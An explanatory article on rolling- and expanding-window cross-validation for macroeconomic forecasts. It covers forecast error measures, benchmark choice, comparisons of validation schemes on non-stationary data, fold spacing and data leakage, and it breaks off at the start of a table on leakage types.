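# Rolling-window cross-validation for economic forecasts: what it measures, and when its stability estimates mislead

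## Testing a forecast on the past: the basic terms

Rolling-window cross-validation estimates how accurate a forecasting method is likely to be. A researcher fits the method on one stretch of past data, forecasts the months or quarters that came next, and compares the forecasts with what happened. The researcher then moves the stretch forward and repeats the test. Cross-validation is any test that keeps part of the data out of the fitting and scores the method on that part. An economist in 2008 had no figures from 2012, so economists need a version that fits the method only on data from before the period being forecast.

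### An economic forecast and its error

An economic forecast is a statement, made in advance, about the value of some economic quantity. In the United States, the quantities that get the most attention are growth in real GDP (the country's total output, adjusted for price changes), usually quoted as an annual rate, and inflation, the rate at which a price index rises. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia surveys a panel of professional forecasters on both every quarter. In its *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the median forecast from 32 forecasters was 2.5% real GDP growth for that quarter.

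Growth in that quarter is the target. The forecast origin is the date at which the panel made its forecast, here August 2026, and the forecast may use only information available by then. The horizon is the number of periods between the origin and the target. The panel also forecast growth for the four quarters after that, at 2.3%, 2.1%, 2.1% and 2.2%, so this origin has five horizons, from zero (the quarter already under way) to four quarters ahead.

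One target can also have many origins. For the same third quarter, the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2.2%, down from 2.3% in the previous survey. Chinn's *GDPNow Goes Gangbusters* (2026) reported on 17 September that the Atlanta Fed's statistical model forecast was 5.1%.

The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. If y(t+h) is the value of the target h periods after origin t, and ŷ(t+h|t) is the forecast made at t, then

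e(t+h|t) = y(t+h) − ŷ(t+h|t)

A positive error means that the forecast was too low. The size of the error depends on which published figure counts as the outcome. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles US GDP, first put third-quarter growth at 3.4%. Four weeks later, BEA raised the figure to 4.3% in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Against the first figure, the August panel's error was 0.9 points and the Atlanta model's was −1.7. Against the second, the errors were 1.8 and −0.8, which makes the model the more accurate of the two. A data vintage is a dataset exactly as it stood on a given date.

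Inflation forecasts work the same way. Cameron (2026), in *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*, reported that US consumer prices rose 0.4% in October 2026 against a consensus forecast of 0.3%, an error of 0.1 percentage points. (Nobody could score a forecast of the twelve-month rate for that month, because a government shutdown had left no October 2025 figure.) Errors that small are common when the target is a few weeks away, but longer horizons leave more time for events that change the outcome. Early in 2026 the Philadelphia panel expected consumer prices to rise at an annual rate of 2.7% in the second quarter, and one survey later it expected 6.0%. The panel gave the lower forecast before US and Israeli strikes on Iran raised energy prices, according to Mortgage Professional America's *Inflation forecast nearly doubles to 6%, raising pressure on mortgage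 rates* (2026).

### Scoring a set of forecasts

A single error tells little about a method, so forecasters average over many. The usual measure is the mean squared forecast error, or MSFE. For P forecasts at the same horizon, with errors e₁ to e_P,

MSFE = (e₁² + e₂² + … + e_P²) / P

RMSFE = √MSFE

Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling and gives large misses much more weight than small ones. Taking the root brings the measure back to the units of the target, here percentage points of growth. To compare a model with a simpler rival, or benchmark, forecasters divide one by the other:

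relative RMSFE = RMSFE of the model / RMSFE of the benchmark

A value below 1 means that the model was more accurate.

The table shows the arithmetic for two quarters of US growth, which are far too few to judge any forecaster. It compares the Philadelphia panel's forecast for the quarter in progress with two simple forecasts. The first repeats the previous quarter's growth, taken from BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). The second is always 3.1%, the average US growth rate since 1947 according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Errors are in brackets.

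| Quarter | Growth (%) | Survey panel | Same as last quarter | Average since 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 Q2 | 2.2 | 2.1 (0.1) | 2.1 (0.1) | 3.1 (−0.9) |
| 2026 Q3 | 4.3 | 2.5 (1.8) | 1.5 (2.8) | 3.1 (1.2) |
| MSFE | | 1.63 | 3.93 | 1.13 |
| RMSFE | | 1.27 | 1.98 | 1.06 |

The panel's relative RMSFE is 0.64 against the "same as last quarter" rule and 1.20 against the long-run average, so on the same data it is more accurate than the first and less accurate than the second. The ratio also depends on the data vintage. BEA later revised second-quarter growth from 1.5% to 2.2%. A researcher who mistakenly gave the "same as last quarter" rule the revised figure, which nobody had in August, would get a ratio of 0.86 instead of 0.64.

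The table also shows that a single bad quarter can account for most of an MSFE. Almost all of the panel's MSFE comes from the third quarter, because 1.8 squared is 3.24 and 0.1 squared is 0.01. Some forecasting researchers object to the measure altogether, and *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012) lists "do not use Mean Square Error" among its 32 principles. Most economists use it anyway.

### Why the benchmark is usually an autoregression

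An RMSFE of 1.27 points could be excellent in a turbulent decade and poor in a quiet one, which is why forecasters want a yardstick that faced the same quarters. In macroeconomics this is usually an autoregressive model, or AR, which forecasts a series from its own recent values and nothing else. With one past value it reads

ŷ(t+1|t) = a + b·y(t)

where the researcher estimates a and b from past data. Both crude rivals in the table are special cases. If b is 0, the forecast is a constant, such as the long-run average. If a is 0 and b is 1, the forecast is the last observed value. An autoregression lets the data settle somewhere between the two, and so it is harder to beat than a rival that a researcher has picked because it does badly.

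A model that forecasts GDP from its own history is a useful benchmark partly because it needs little data. A model that needs a hundred other data series ought to forecast better, but often it does not. *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), an encyclopedic review of the field, describes simple methods as quite robust and less prone to overfitting than complex ones. Similar benchmarks in finance are the historical average for stock returns and, for exchange rates, the "random walk", which forecasts no change. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021), a survey of the research on changing forecast performance, cites Goyal and Welch's finding that most models with a good past record of predicting the return on shares over safe assets now forecast poorly against the historical average.

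### Why a good fit flatters a model

Researchers test models on held-back data because of overfitting. Least squares, the standard estimation method, picks the coefficients that make the squared errors on the estimation data as small as possible. Those coefficients reflect both real patterns and accidents in that data, and the accidents will not repeat in new data.

The error on the data used to fit a model tends to understate the error on new data, and in the simplest case the gap can be calculated exactly. If a regression model is correct and has k coefficients estimated from n observations, its expected average squared error is σ²(1 − k/n) on the data used for fitting and σ²(1 + k/n) on new outcomes at the same values of the predictors, where σ² is the variance of the unpredictable part of the target. Each extra coefficient therefore lowers the first error and raises the second by σ²/n.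 With ten years of quarterly data (n = 40), the in-sample error is 78% of the error on new outcomes if the model has five coefficients, and about half if it has thirteen. Economists seldom have a correct model, and they have often tried several before choosing one, which makes the in-sample error even more misleading.

For this reason the textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* recommends judging a model only on data that were not used to fit it. Economists do this with pseudo-out-of-sample forecasts, which are forecasts of past dates made as if those dates were still in the future. As Rossi describes it, the researcher estimates the model on observations up to some date and predicts the value h periods later. These forecasts are called "pseudo" because the researcher already knows what happened and may have chosen the model because of it. Rossi also reports the econometrician Francis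 Diebold's argument that someone who wants to test a particular feature of a model, rather than its forecasts, may do better with the whole sample, since holding data back can reduce statistical power.

### Why one cut through the data is not enough

The simplest pseudo-out-of-sample test splits the data once, into an earlier part for training and a later part for testing. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, found no accepted guidance on where to split. Some researchers train on the first 20 years, others reserve the last 10 or 20 years for testing, and one well-known textbook recommends splitting near the end of the sample.

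The choice of cut can decide the result. Hansen and Timmermann worked out what happens when a researcher tries many cuts and reports the most favourable one. In their basic case, a model with one extra coefficient competes against a benchmark without it, and the extra coefficient is worthless. A test at the 5% level should wrongly declare the model better 5% of the time, but this error rate rises to 15% if the researcher searches every cut between 10% and 90% of the way through the sample. It is still above 10% if the search covers only cuts between 80% and 90%. False successes cluster at late cuts, which leave a short test period, while a model with a real advantage is more likely to show it when the cut comes early. The error rate can rise without anyone cheating, because a research community that has tried many cuts will tend to pass on the ones that worked.

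A researcher who moves the forecast origin forward, re-estimating the model as new observations arrive, still has to choose the date of the first scored forecast. But repeated origins provide a series of errors spread over many dates instead of a single result.

### Regimes, recessions and breaks

Hansen and Timmermann's 15% arises by chance alone in an economy that never changes, but real economies do change. A series is stationary if its average, its variability and the link between neighbouring values stay the same over time, and non-stationary otherwise. The level of GDP is non-stationary because it grows, so forecasters work with its growth rate, but growth rates can be non-stationary too.

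A structural break is a lasting change in the relation that a model estimates. If a one-point rise in unemployment used to go with half a point less inflation and now goes with no change in inflation, data from before the break will distort the model's estimates. A regime is a period when the economy behaves in roughly the same way, such as an expansion or a recession. Regimes can return, so old data from a similar regime may still be useful. Forecasters can rarely tell at the time whether a change will last.

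The standard dates for US recessions come from a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation. The committee identifies the months in which economic activity peaked and bottomed out. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* defines a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee weighs depth, breadth and duration together, so an extreme reading on one can make up for a weaker reading on another. It looks at several monthly series and in recent decades has put most weight on employment and on personal income excluding government transfers. It does not use the rule, common in newspapers, that a recession is two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, which the 2001 recession did not meet.

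The committee has also taken between 4 and 21 months to announce turning points, according to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*. It announced the economy's December 2007 peak on 1 December 2008. Researchers can use these dates afterwards to sort forecast errors into recession and expansion, but forecasters did not have them at the time.

The committee has dated only four recessions since the one that ended in November 1982. Together they lasted 36 months out of about 44 years, and half of those months were in the 2007–09 recession.

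Several episodes come up often in forecast evaluation. In the mid-1980s the volatility of many US economic series fell sharply, the start of what economists call the Great Moderation. Forecast errors can shrink in such a period without any improvement in the method, because the series vary less. In 2007–09, relations among economic variables changed abruptly. Rossi plots forecasts of US growth three quarters ahead by the Federal Reserve and the Philadelphia panel. Both were roughly on target from 2003 to 2007 and then badly underestimated the fall in output, so a test period ending in 2007 would have made them look accurate.

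The pandemic recession lasted only two months, from the February 2020 peak to the April trough, but the committee counted it as a recession because the drop was so deep and widespread. Inflation then surged in 2021–23. Consumer prices rose 22.0% over the five years to October 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026*, 2026), compared with the roughly 10% that steady inflation of 2% a year would have produced. That period includes much of the surge and the 2026 rise in energy prices. Forecasters had misjudged inflation before. In Rossi's data, the Federal Reserve and the panel forecast too little inflation through the 1970s and too much for two decades after 1980.

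Rossi shows that breaks in a model's coefficients are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecast accuracy, so checking for breaks is not enough. In her simplest example, the forecast always equals a country's average growth. The forecast never changes, but its errors are close to zero in ordinary times, positive in booms and negative in recessions, and they may average out to zero over a long enough period.

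Suppose a method's errors have stayed about the same size in each past window since the mid-1980s. What can a forecaster infer about the method's errors in the next recession, given how few recessions the record contains? And if the record is for GDP growth, can the forecaster infer anything about how well the method would predict inflation or unemployment?

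## How rolling and expanding windows produce a score

How much a forecaster can infer from a method's past errors depends partly on which errors the researcher collected. In rolling and expanding tests, the researcher collects them by a fixed procedure with half a dozen settings, each of which can change the score.

### The procedure and its settings

Take a series of T observations, one model and one horizon h. The researcher

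1. chooses a first training length R and puts the first forecast origin, t, at observation R;
2. fits the model on the training window, which covers observations t−R+1 to t if the window is rolling and observations 1 to t if it is expanding;
3. forecasts the value at t+h and records the error e(t+h|t);
4. moves the origin forward by a step of s periods and returns to the fitting, stopping when the target would lie beyond the last observation;
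5. computes the RMSFE from all the recorded errors.

Each round of fitting and forecasting is a fold, and the number of folds is

P = ⌊(T − R − h)/s⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. Quarterly US GDP growth since 1947 comes to about 320 observations. With a first training length of 20 years (R = 80), a horizon of one quarter and a step of one quarter, the test has 240 folds. With a step of four quarters it has 60.

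At the first origin the two kinds of window contain the same data. From the second fold on, the rolling window drops its oldest observation each time it gains a new one, while the expanding window keeps everything. (How long a rolling window should be is a large question with its own literature.)

The refitting frequency is separate from the step. At each new origin, a researcher using an autoregression with two coefficients can put the latest value of the series into the equation and either keep the old coefficients or re-estimate them. Re-estimating two coefficients 240 times takes almost no computing time, but refitting a large neural network that often may take a lot, so some researchers forecast at every origin and refit at every fourth or twelfth. The sensible choice is to refit as often as the forecaster would in real use.

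The RMSFE in step 5 pools all the squared errors before taking the root. Some researchers instead compute an RMSFE for each fold and average those, which gives large misses less weight. When a test covers several horizons, pooling their errors hides how fast the errors grow with the horizon, so reporting each horizon separately is better.

Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, points to a 1972 paper by Armstrong and Grohman as one of the first descriptions of a rolling origin. He credits Makridakis (1990) with the first use of a growing window in time-series forecasting, and cites Swanson and White (1997) for the argument that a fixed-length window lets a model discard "older and less relevant observations". The standard reference for the settings is Tashman's *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (2000),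 which covers where to split the series, whether the origin is fixed or rolls, whether the coefficients are re-estimated, whether the window is fixed or rolling, and whether there is one test period or several. Tashman wrote that researchers had not analysed these choices formally, which made accuracy studies hard to replicate and compare. For a single series he recommended rolling origins, re-estimated coefficients and several test periods. He also found that few forecasting programs ran such tests adequately.

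A "rolling origin" test can use either a rolling or an expanding window, because the origin moves forward in both. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, list "time series cross-validation" and "prequential evaluation" as other names for the same test. Schnaubelt uses "rolling-origin" for a scheme that scores each fitted model on all the later data, so the most recent observations count several times. Because the terms vary in this way, anyone comparing two published scores has to check the settings behind each one.

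### Ten quarters by hand

Suppose growth over ten quarters was 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, −4, 1 and 3 percent, and the model forecasts the next quarter as the mean of its training window. With a first training window of four quarters, a horizon of one quarter and a step of one quarter, there are six folds, and the targets are quarters 5 to 10. Errors are in brackets.

| Target quarter | Growth | Rolling window of 4 | Expanding window |
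|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2.50 (−0.50) | 2.50 (−0.50) |
| 6 | 3 | 2.50 (0.50) | 2.40 (0.60) |
| 7 | 2 | 2.50 (−0.50) | 2.50 (−0.50) |
| 8 | −4 | 2.50 (−6.50) | 2.43 (−6.43) |
| 9 | 1 | 0.75 (0.25) | 1.63 (−0.63) |
| 10 | 3 | 0.50 (2.50) | 1.56 (1.44) |
| Sum of squared errors | | 49.31 | 44.66 |
| RMSFE, all six folds | | 2.87 | 2.73 |
| RMSFE, first three folds | | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The rolling window scores better over the first three folds, but the expanding window scores better over all six. Quarter 8 accounts for 86% of the rolling window's squared error and 93% of the expanding window's. Both forecasts missed that quarter's slump by almost the same amount, so most of each score comes from an error that the choice of window hardly affected.

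The fold that forecasts quarter 10 accounts for 4.16 of the 4.65 difference in squared error between the two windows. The slump is one of the four quarters in the rolling window, where it pulls the forecast down to 0.5, but only one of nine in the expanding window. Growth came back to 3, so the rolling window had the larger error. If growth in quarter 10 had been 0, the rolling window would have had the lower score, 2.69 against 2.74.

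The other settings also change the score. A horizon of two quarters leaves five folds and gives the rolling window an RMSFE of 3.16. If the researcher fits the model only once, at quarter 4, the RMSFE is 2.75. This is lower than the rolling window's 2.87, because the forecast stays at 2.5 through the slump, but slightly higher than the expanding window's 2.73. Averaging the six fold scores instead of pooling the squared errors gives 1.79.

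### k-fold and blocked cross-validation

The rolling test in the example scored six of the ten quarters and fitted each forecast on only four, a serious drawback when the series is short. K-fold cross-validation, the usual scheme in machine learning, uses the data more fully. The researcher shuffles the observations, divides them into k equal parts, fits the model on all parts but one, scores it on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been scored. Blocked cross-validation skips the shuffling, so each part is an unbroken stretch of time. Some versions also leave a gap between the test block and the training data on either side of it.

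Cross-validating the ten-quarter series in five blocks of two quarters each gives an RMSFE of 2.25, compared with 2.87 for the rolling window. The score is lower mostly because the slump is now one of ten scored quarters instead of one of six. But the forecast for quarters 1 and 2 is 1.5, the mean of quarters 3 to 10. No forecaster could have produced it at the time, because that mean includes the slump, which was at least six quarters away.

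Whether that matters depends on the series. If the economy behaves the same way throughout, the mean of later quarters is as good a guide to the typical quarter as the mean of earlier ones. *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) considers models that forecast a series purely from its own past values. The data for such a model form a table in which each row holds one outcome and the few values before it, and k-fold shuffles the rows. The paper shows that standard k-fold is usable for these models if their errors are uncorrelated, which happens, for example, when the model includes a more appropriate model as a special case. An autoregression with too few past values fails this condition because its errors still contain a pattern. Schnaubelt adds that the result assumes a stationary series.

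In practice a researcher would fit a generous number of lags, check the errors for correlation, and use k-fold only if there is none. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that even this is not quite enough. Let μ be the best possible forecast of an observation, ε the part nobody could predict, and μ̃ the forecast from a model fitted without that observation. The squared error is

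(μ + ε − μ̃)² = ε² + 2(μ − μ̃)ε + (μ − μ̃)²

The last term distinguishes good models from bad ones. The comparison is fair if the middle term averages zero, which requires μ̃ to be unrelated to ε, as it is with independent data. In an autoregression, however, a surprise today raises today's value, which feeds into tomorrow's, and under k-fold tomorrow's value is in the training data. The fitted coefficients therefore depend on a surprise that should not be available to the model. Lusompa shows that the middle term is generally not zero even when the errors form a martingale difference sequence, meaning that past errors never help to predict the next one.

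The one exception in the proof is the last observation in the sample, where the term is exactly zero because all the training data come earlier. Every fold of a one-step rolling or expanding test is in the same position, so those tests avoid this bias but have smaller training sets. The k-fold bias also fades as the sample grows. Lusompa's note does not estimate its size, so a researcher with 200 quarters of data has reason for care but cannot tell from the note how much the bias matters.

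### Which scheme comes closest to the true error?

Theory covers stationary series and well-chosen models. To study other cases, researchers hide the end of a series, use each scheme to estimate a model's error from the rest, and compare the estimates with the model's actual error on the hidden part.

Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared 11 schemes for estimating forecast error on 62 real series. Each scheme estimated the error from the first 70% of a series, and the last 30% was used to measure the true error. A statistical test classed half the series as stationary and half as non-stationary. On the stationary series, ordinary shuffled k-fold had the best average rank. On the non-stationary series it was among the worst, and the best were a single split near the end and a repeated split. The repeated split, which resembles a rolling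 window with random origins, picks a date, trains on a stretch before it equal to 60% of the available data, tests on the next 10%, and repeats this ten times. Across all 62 series, k-fold and its variants tended to underestimate the true error, and the schemes that preserve time order tended to overestimate it.

This comparison was also fairer than some earlier ones. Cerqueira and colleagues point out that previous studies gave k-fold several folds but the time-ordered method only one split, and mostly used artificial stationary series. When the team repeated the artificial experiments, k-fold again generally beat a single split, but the expanding and sliding block tests beat k-fold on one of the three processes.

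The evidence against k-fold on non-stationary series is stronger than the evidence for it on stationary ones. Shuffled k-fold's first place on stationary data comes from 31 series with widely varying ranks, and Cerqueira and colleagues cite a study of time-ordered Twitter data in which it did significantly worse than blocked k-fold. The series Cerqueira and colleagues used were half-hourly, hourly or daily, far more frequent than quarterly GDP, and many had thousands of observations. On the real series, their block-by-block tests, with both expanding and sliding windows, did not perform as well as the repeated split.

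Real series differ in too many ways to show why one scheme fails, so Schnaubelt generated artificial series and broke stationarity in one controlled way at a time. He ran 1,000 replications of each case, with 10,000 observations per series. Each model forecast the next value from the previous five. The schemes estimated the error from the first 80% of each series, using ten folds where a scheme has folds, and the last 20% gave the true error. He measured error as the share of the target's variance that the model fails to explain. The table gives the mean squared gap between the estimated and true error for a linear model, multiplied by 100. Lower values are better.

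| What changes in the series | Shuffled k-fold | Blocked k-fold | Rolling window | Expanding window | Last 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.087 |
| The mean jumps | 2.60 | 1.13 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| The coefficients shrink by 10% | 0.190 | 0.167 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.119 |
| The coefficients jump | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 0.73 |
| The coefficients cycle | 0.277 | 0.265 | 0.301 | 0.301 | 0.487 |
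| The variance falls | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.043 | 0.111 |

When the series is stable, k-fold is slightly better, but the choice hardly matters. When the mean jumps, shuffled k-fold underestimates the unexplained share by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for blocked k-fold and 1.9 for the rolling window. Shuffling explains this well because it puts observations from every level the series has reached into the training data, including the level on which the model is about to be scored. A real forecaster has no such data when the series moves to a new level.

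When the coefficients drift, which is the case closest to gradual structural change in an economy, both moving windows roughly halve the error of k-fold, while blocking reduces it much less. When the coefficients jump, a single split that uses only the last 10% of the data has the lowest error in the table, since that stretch is most like the hidden future. When the coefficients change in a regular cycle, k-fold has the lowest error, because the past and future contain the same phases.

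Schnaubelt explains the pattern with an approximation for a model that uses one past value. If φ₁ is the coefficient in the middle of the training data, φ₂ the coefficient at the time of the forecast and n the number of training observations, then, leaving out a term for curvature within the window,

R² ≈ φ₂² − (φ₂ − φ₁)² − (1 − φ₁²)/n

where R² is the share of variance that the model explains. The first term is the most any model of this kind could achieve. The second is the cost of training on a different economy, and the third is the cost of estimating from limited data. Suppose the coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The best attainable R² is 0.09, and the change takes away 0.04 of it. With 40 training quarters the estimation cost is about 0.019, and doubling the window to 80 saves only half of that. A k-fold test has training data on both sides of most test blocks, so it meets smaller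 differences between φ₁ and φ₂ than a forecaster at the end of the sample does.

The trade-off shifts when the sample is short, because the third term is tiny with thousands of observations but substantial with 40. Schnaubelt's results on 10,000-observation series therefore probably understate the case for k-fold on quarterly data, and he himself concludes that k-fold may be preferable for small samples or periodic changes. K-fold's good results when the variance falls also need careful interpretation, because his measure divides the squared error by the variance of the target. A calmer economy does not by itself lower that score, though it would lower an ordinary RMSFE.

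The time-ordered schemes differ little. With the linear model, the rolling window had an average rank of 4.26 among eight schemes and the expanding window 4.27, across all the artificial series in which something changes. Blocked k-fold averaged 4.46 and shuffled k-fold 5.19. Differences above 0.11 are statistically significant.

Schnaubelt then tested the schemes on real daily prices of S&P 500 shares from 1990 to 2015. In each replication, a model trained on about five years of data for 250 shares predicted which would beat the day's median return. Shuffled k-fold again gave the worst estimates and the time-ordered schemes the best. The gap between them was about 10% of the estimated error, which is large enough to reverse many published comparisons between forecasting models.

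### Tuning inside a window

Many models have settings that fitting does not determine. The lasso, for example, is a regression that penalizes large coefficients and sets many of them to zero, and the researcher has to choose the size of the penalty. One way to do this is with a second layer of cross-validation inside each training window. At every origin, the researcher splits the window again, tries a range of penalties, keeps the one with the smallest error, refits the model on the whole window and then forecasts. The inner layer can be k-fold even if the outer layer rolls, because the inner layer uses no data from after the origin. The Stata package *lassopack* (Ahrens, Hansen and Schaffer, 2019) offers both k-fold and rolling cross-validation for this purpose.

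To choose a penalty in the inner layer, the researcher only needs the estimated errors to rank the candidates correctly. Schnaubelt notes that an estimate with a large but constant bias can still lead to the best model, while a noisy one may not. This favours k-fold, which scores more observations. Lusompa objects that the bias generally varies between candidate models and so can change the choice.

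Macroeconomists who tune machine-learning models often face this decision. Lusompa lists *How is machine learning useful for macroeconomic forecasting?* (2022), by Goulet Coulombe, Leroux, Stevanovic and Surprenant, among the works expressing the conventional view that cross-validation performs well if the errors are unpredictable. The disagreement matters less for the final score than it seems to, because if k-fold picks a poor penalty, the outer rolling test still includes the resulting forecast errors.

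### Fold spacing and missed events

Researchers often space their origins widely to save computing time, but the score can then depend on the starting quarter, even when every fold is correct. In the ten-quarter example, a step of two quarters starting at quarter 4 gives targets in quarters 5, 7 and 9, and the rolling window's RMSFE is 0.43. Starting one quarter later gives targets in quarters 6, 8 and 10 and an RMSFE of 4.03. The model and data are the same, but the first set of targets leaves out the slump.

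For example, *A Three-Factor Hull—White Scenario Generator for Macro-Financial Stress Forecasting* (Qadi, Schröder and Medda, 2026) presents a model that turns a path for the yield curve (interest rates on loans of different lengths) into forecasts of five weekly variables, including the weekly change in the federal funds rate, the US central bank's policy rate. The paper tests the model with an expanding window and 31 origins, spaced 13 weeks apart between January 2017 and June 2024, and compares it with a forecast of no change.

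At a horizon of 26 weeks, the no-change forecast had an RMSFE of exactly zero. The horizon is twice the step, so each target week fell in the same week of the quarter as the origins. The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee meets roughly every six weeks, and none of its rate changes fell in the 31 target weeks, although the test period included the steep increases of 2022. At a horizon of four weeks, with the same origins, the forecast's RMSFE was about 16 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

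The benchmark's RMSFE at 26 weeks was zero, so an autoregression with an RMSFE of 0.4 basis points lost to it, and the relative RMSFE could not be calculated because it would require dividing by zero. The model's 80% forecast intervals contained the outcome at all 31 origins, and the standard test rejected them as too wide. Inflation had the same problem at 12 weeks. The researchers had carried each monthly figure forward until the next release, so the weekly change was zero about three weeks in four, and no release fell in a target week.

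Qadi and colleagues spotted both cases and left them out of their tests of equal accuracy. However, their headline count, in which their model beats the no-change forecast in 8 of 15 combinations of variable and horizon, still includes the two impossible ones. They also reported results separately for the three variables that move every week, where the count is 6 of 9.

Weekly origins would have avoided the problem, and they need not have taken much more computation, because the researchers could have kept refitting every 13 weeks and forecast in between. Another solution is to forecast the total change in the policy rate over the 26 weeks, which include about four committee meetings, instead of the change in one particular week. The same problem arises in ordinary macroeconomic data, where a step of 12 on a monthly series tests only one calendar month and a step of four on a quarterly series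 tests only one quarter of the year. Researchers can check for it before fitting any model by listing the target dates and counting how often the series moved on them. At the 26-week horizon, the policy rate moved on none of the 31 target dates.

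## How information from the future gets into the test

In a rolling test, each model trains only on rows dated before the forecast origin, but those rows can still contain numbers from after it. Using information in a test that was not available at the origin is called leakage, and it usually makes a method look more accurate than it would have been at the time. Some leaks are too small to notice, but others can make random noise appear predictable.

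### Targets that end after the origin

Suppose a researcher wants to forecast how much US industrial production will grow over the 12 months from the end of December 2007, the forecast origin. Each row of the training table pairs one month's predictors, such as interest rates and recent growth, with the growth of production over the following 12 months. The target in the December 2006 row runs to December 2007, so it is complete at the origin. The targets in the rows from January to November 2007 are incomplete because they run past the origin. The November target shares 11 of its 12 months with the one the researcher is trying to forecast.

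A program that keeps all rows dated before the origin will keep these 11 rows. The recession began after December 2007, so all 11 targets include at least one month of it. A regression fitted on them would link the conditions of 2007 with falling output, but nobody could have fitted it at the time. With origin t and horizon h, the last usable row is t − h, or slightly earlier in practice, because the Federal Reserve publishes each month's production figure in the middle of the next month. On 31 December 2007 the latest figure was for November, so the last row with a complete target was November 2006.

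The mistake is easy to make because the researcher usually builds the table once, before splitting it. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes the same error in tests of LSTMs, a type of neural network for sequences. Researchers cut the series into overlapping stretches of inputs and outputs before dividing them into training and test sets, so values from the test period end up in the training set.

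Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, measured how large this leak can get when the predictors carry no information about the target. Li generated 3,000 independent random numbers and made the target at each step the sum of the next 20. The predictors were four moving averages of past numbers, and the model was a nearest-neighbour regression, which forecasts the target of the training row with the most similar predictors. The true correlation between forecast and outcome is zero. The table shows the correlation Li measured in the test after removing different numbers of training observations on each side of the one being scored.

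| Observations removed on each side | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 16 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported correlation | 0.340 | 0.134 | 0.071 | 0.040 | 0.012 | about 0 |

An investor whose forecasts had a real correlation of 0.34 with future returns would become very rich. The 0.34 here arises because neighbouring targets share most of their terms. If the underlying numbers are independent, two targets that each cover H periods and start d periods apart have a correlation of (H − d)/H, which falls to zero when d reaches H. For 12-month growth rates that start one month apart, this gives a correlation of 0.92. A nearest-neighbour model is an extreme case because it copies single rows. A regression with a few coefficients would gain much less from the overlap.

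Shuffled 5-fold cross-validation on the same data gave a correlation of 0.32. Using five unbroken blocks gave only 0.004, although it used just as much future data, because most test observations were far from the training data. In a block of 600 observations, only about 6% lie close enough to an edge for their targets to overlap with a training target. The overlap can be much larger in macroeconomic forecasting. If a researcher divides 20 years of monthly data into ten blocks of 24 months and forecasts 12 months ahead, 22 of the 24 months in an interior block have targets that overlap with the training data.

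To prevent this in a rolling or expanding test, the researcher leaves a gap by dropping the last h − 1 rows before the origin, or more if publication is slow. The researcher can instead fit a one-month-ahead model and feed its forecasts back in 12 times, which needs no such gap because every one-month target except the latest is complete. A gap makes the sample a little smaller. Li shows that if every fold trains only on the past, the smallest training set and the scored period can together cover at most 1 − H/T of the sample. With T = 240 months, a horizon of H = 12 months and a first training set of 40% of the sample, the test can score at most 55%.

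Schemes that train on both sides of the test data need a gap on both sides. In 1994, Burman, Chow and Nolan proposed h-block cross-validation, which scores one observation at a time and removes the h observations on either side of it from the training set. Racine (2000) showed in *Consistent cross-validatory model-selection for dependent data* that this method does not reliably pick the simplest correct model, even with unlimited data, and proposed hv-block cross-validation, which scores a block of observations instead of one. *hv-Block Cross Validation is not a BIBD* (2019) found a mistake in the reasoning behind hv-block, which leaves open whether the method solves the problem.

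Finance uses the terms purging and embargo for the same idea. Purging removes training rows whose targets overlap with the test block. An embargo removes a further stretch after the block, because the effects of an event in the test period may linger in later data. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) divides the sample into six intervals, tests on each in turn and drops five days of data on either side of it. More data is lost when the data are monthly. With 240 months in five blocks, a 12-month horizon and a 12-month embargo, an interior fold loses 12 months before the test block and 24 after it, which is 36 of its 192 training months.

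Even with purging and an embargo, k-fold cross-validation can train a model on data from after the test period. The 2022 paper notes that its procedure sometimes does this, and it also uses a plain split in time order. Li makes the more general point that a gap between training and test data can deal with dependence that fades over time but not with lasting change in the economy. A model trained on the 2010s and tested on 2008 has learned from the regime that followed, however many months the researcher removes in between.

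### Preparing the whole series at once

Most researchers clean and transform their data before they fit a model, by subtracting means, filling gaps, removing outliers, smoothing out noise and choosing which variables to keep. If they do this on the full sample, every later split uses data already transformed with information from the test period. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) notes that making the folds afterwards "cannot remove information that the fitted transformation has already used". The general fix is to estimate every step of the preparation on the training window and apply it unchanged to the test data.

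How much a leak matters depends on the step where it occurs. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) ran 5-fold cross-validation on 2,047 public datasets, once correctly and once with a single deliberate leak. Each task was to sort cases into two groups. Roth measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random case from one group above a random case from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

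| Leak | Average gain in AUC |
|---|---|
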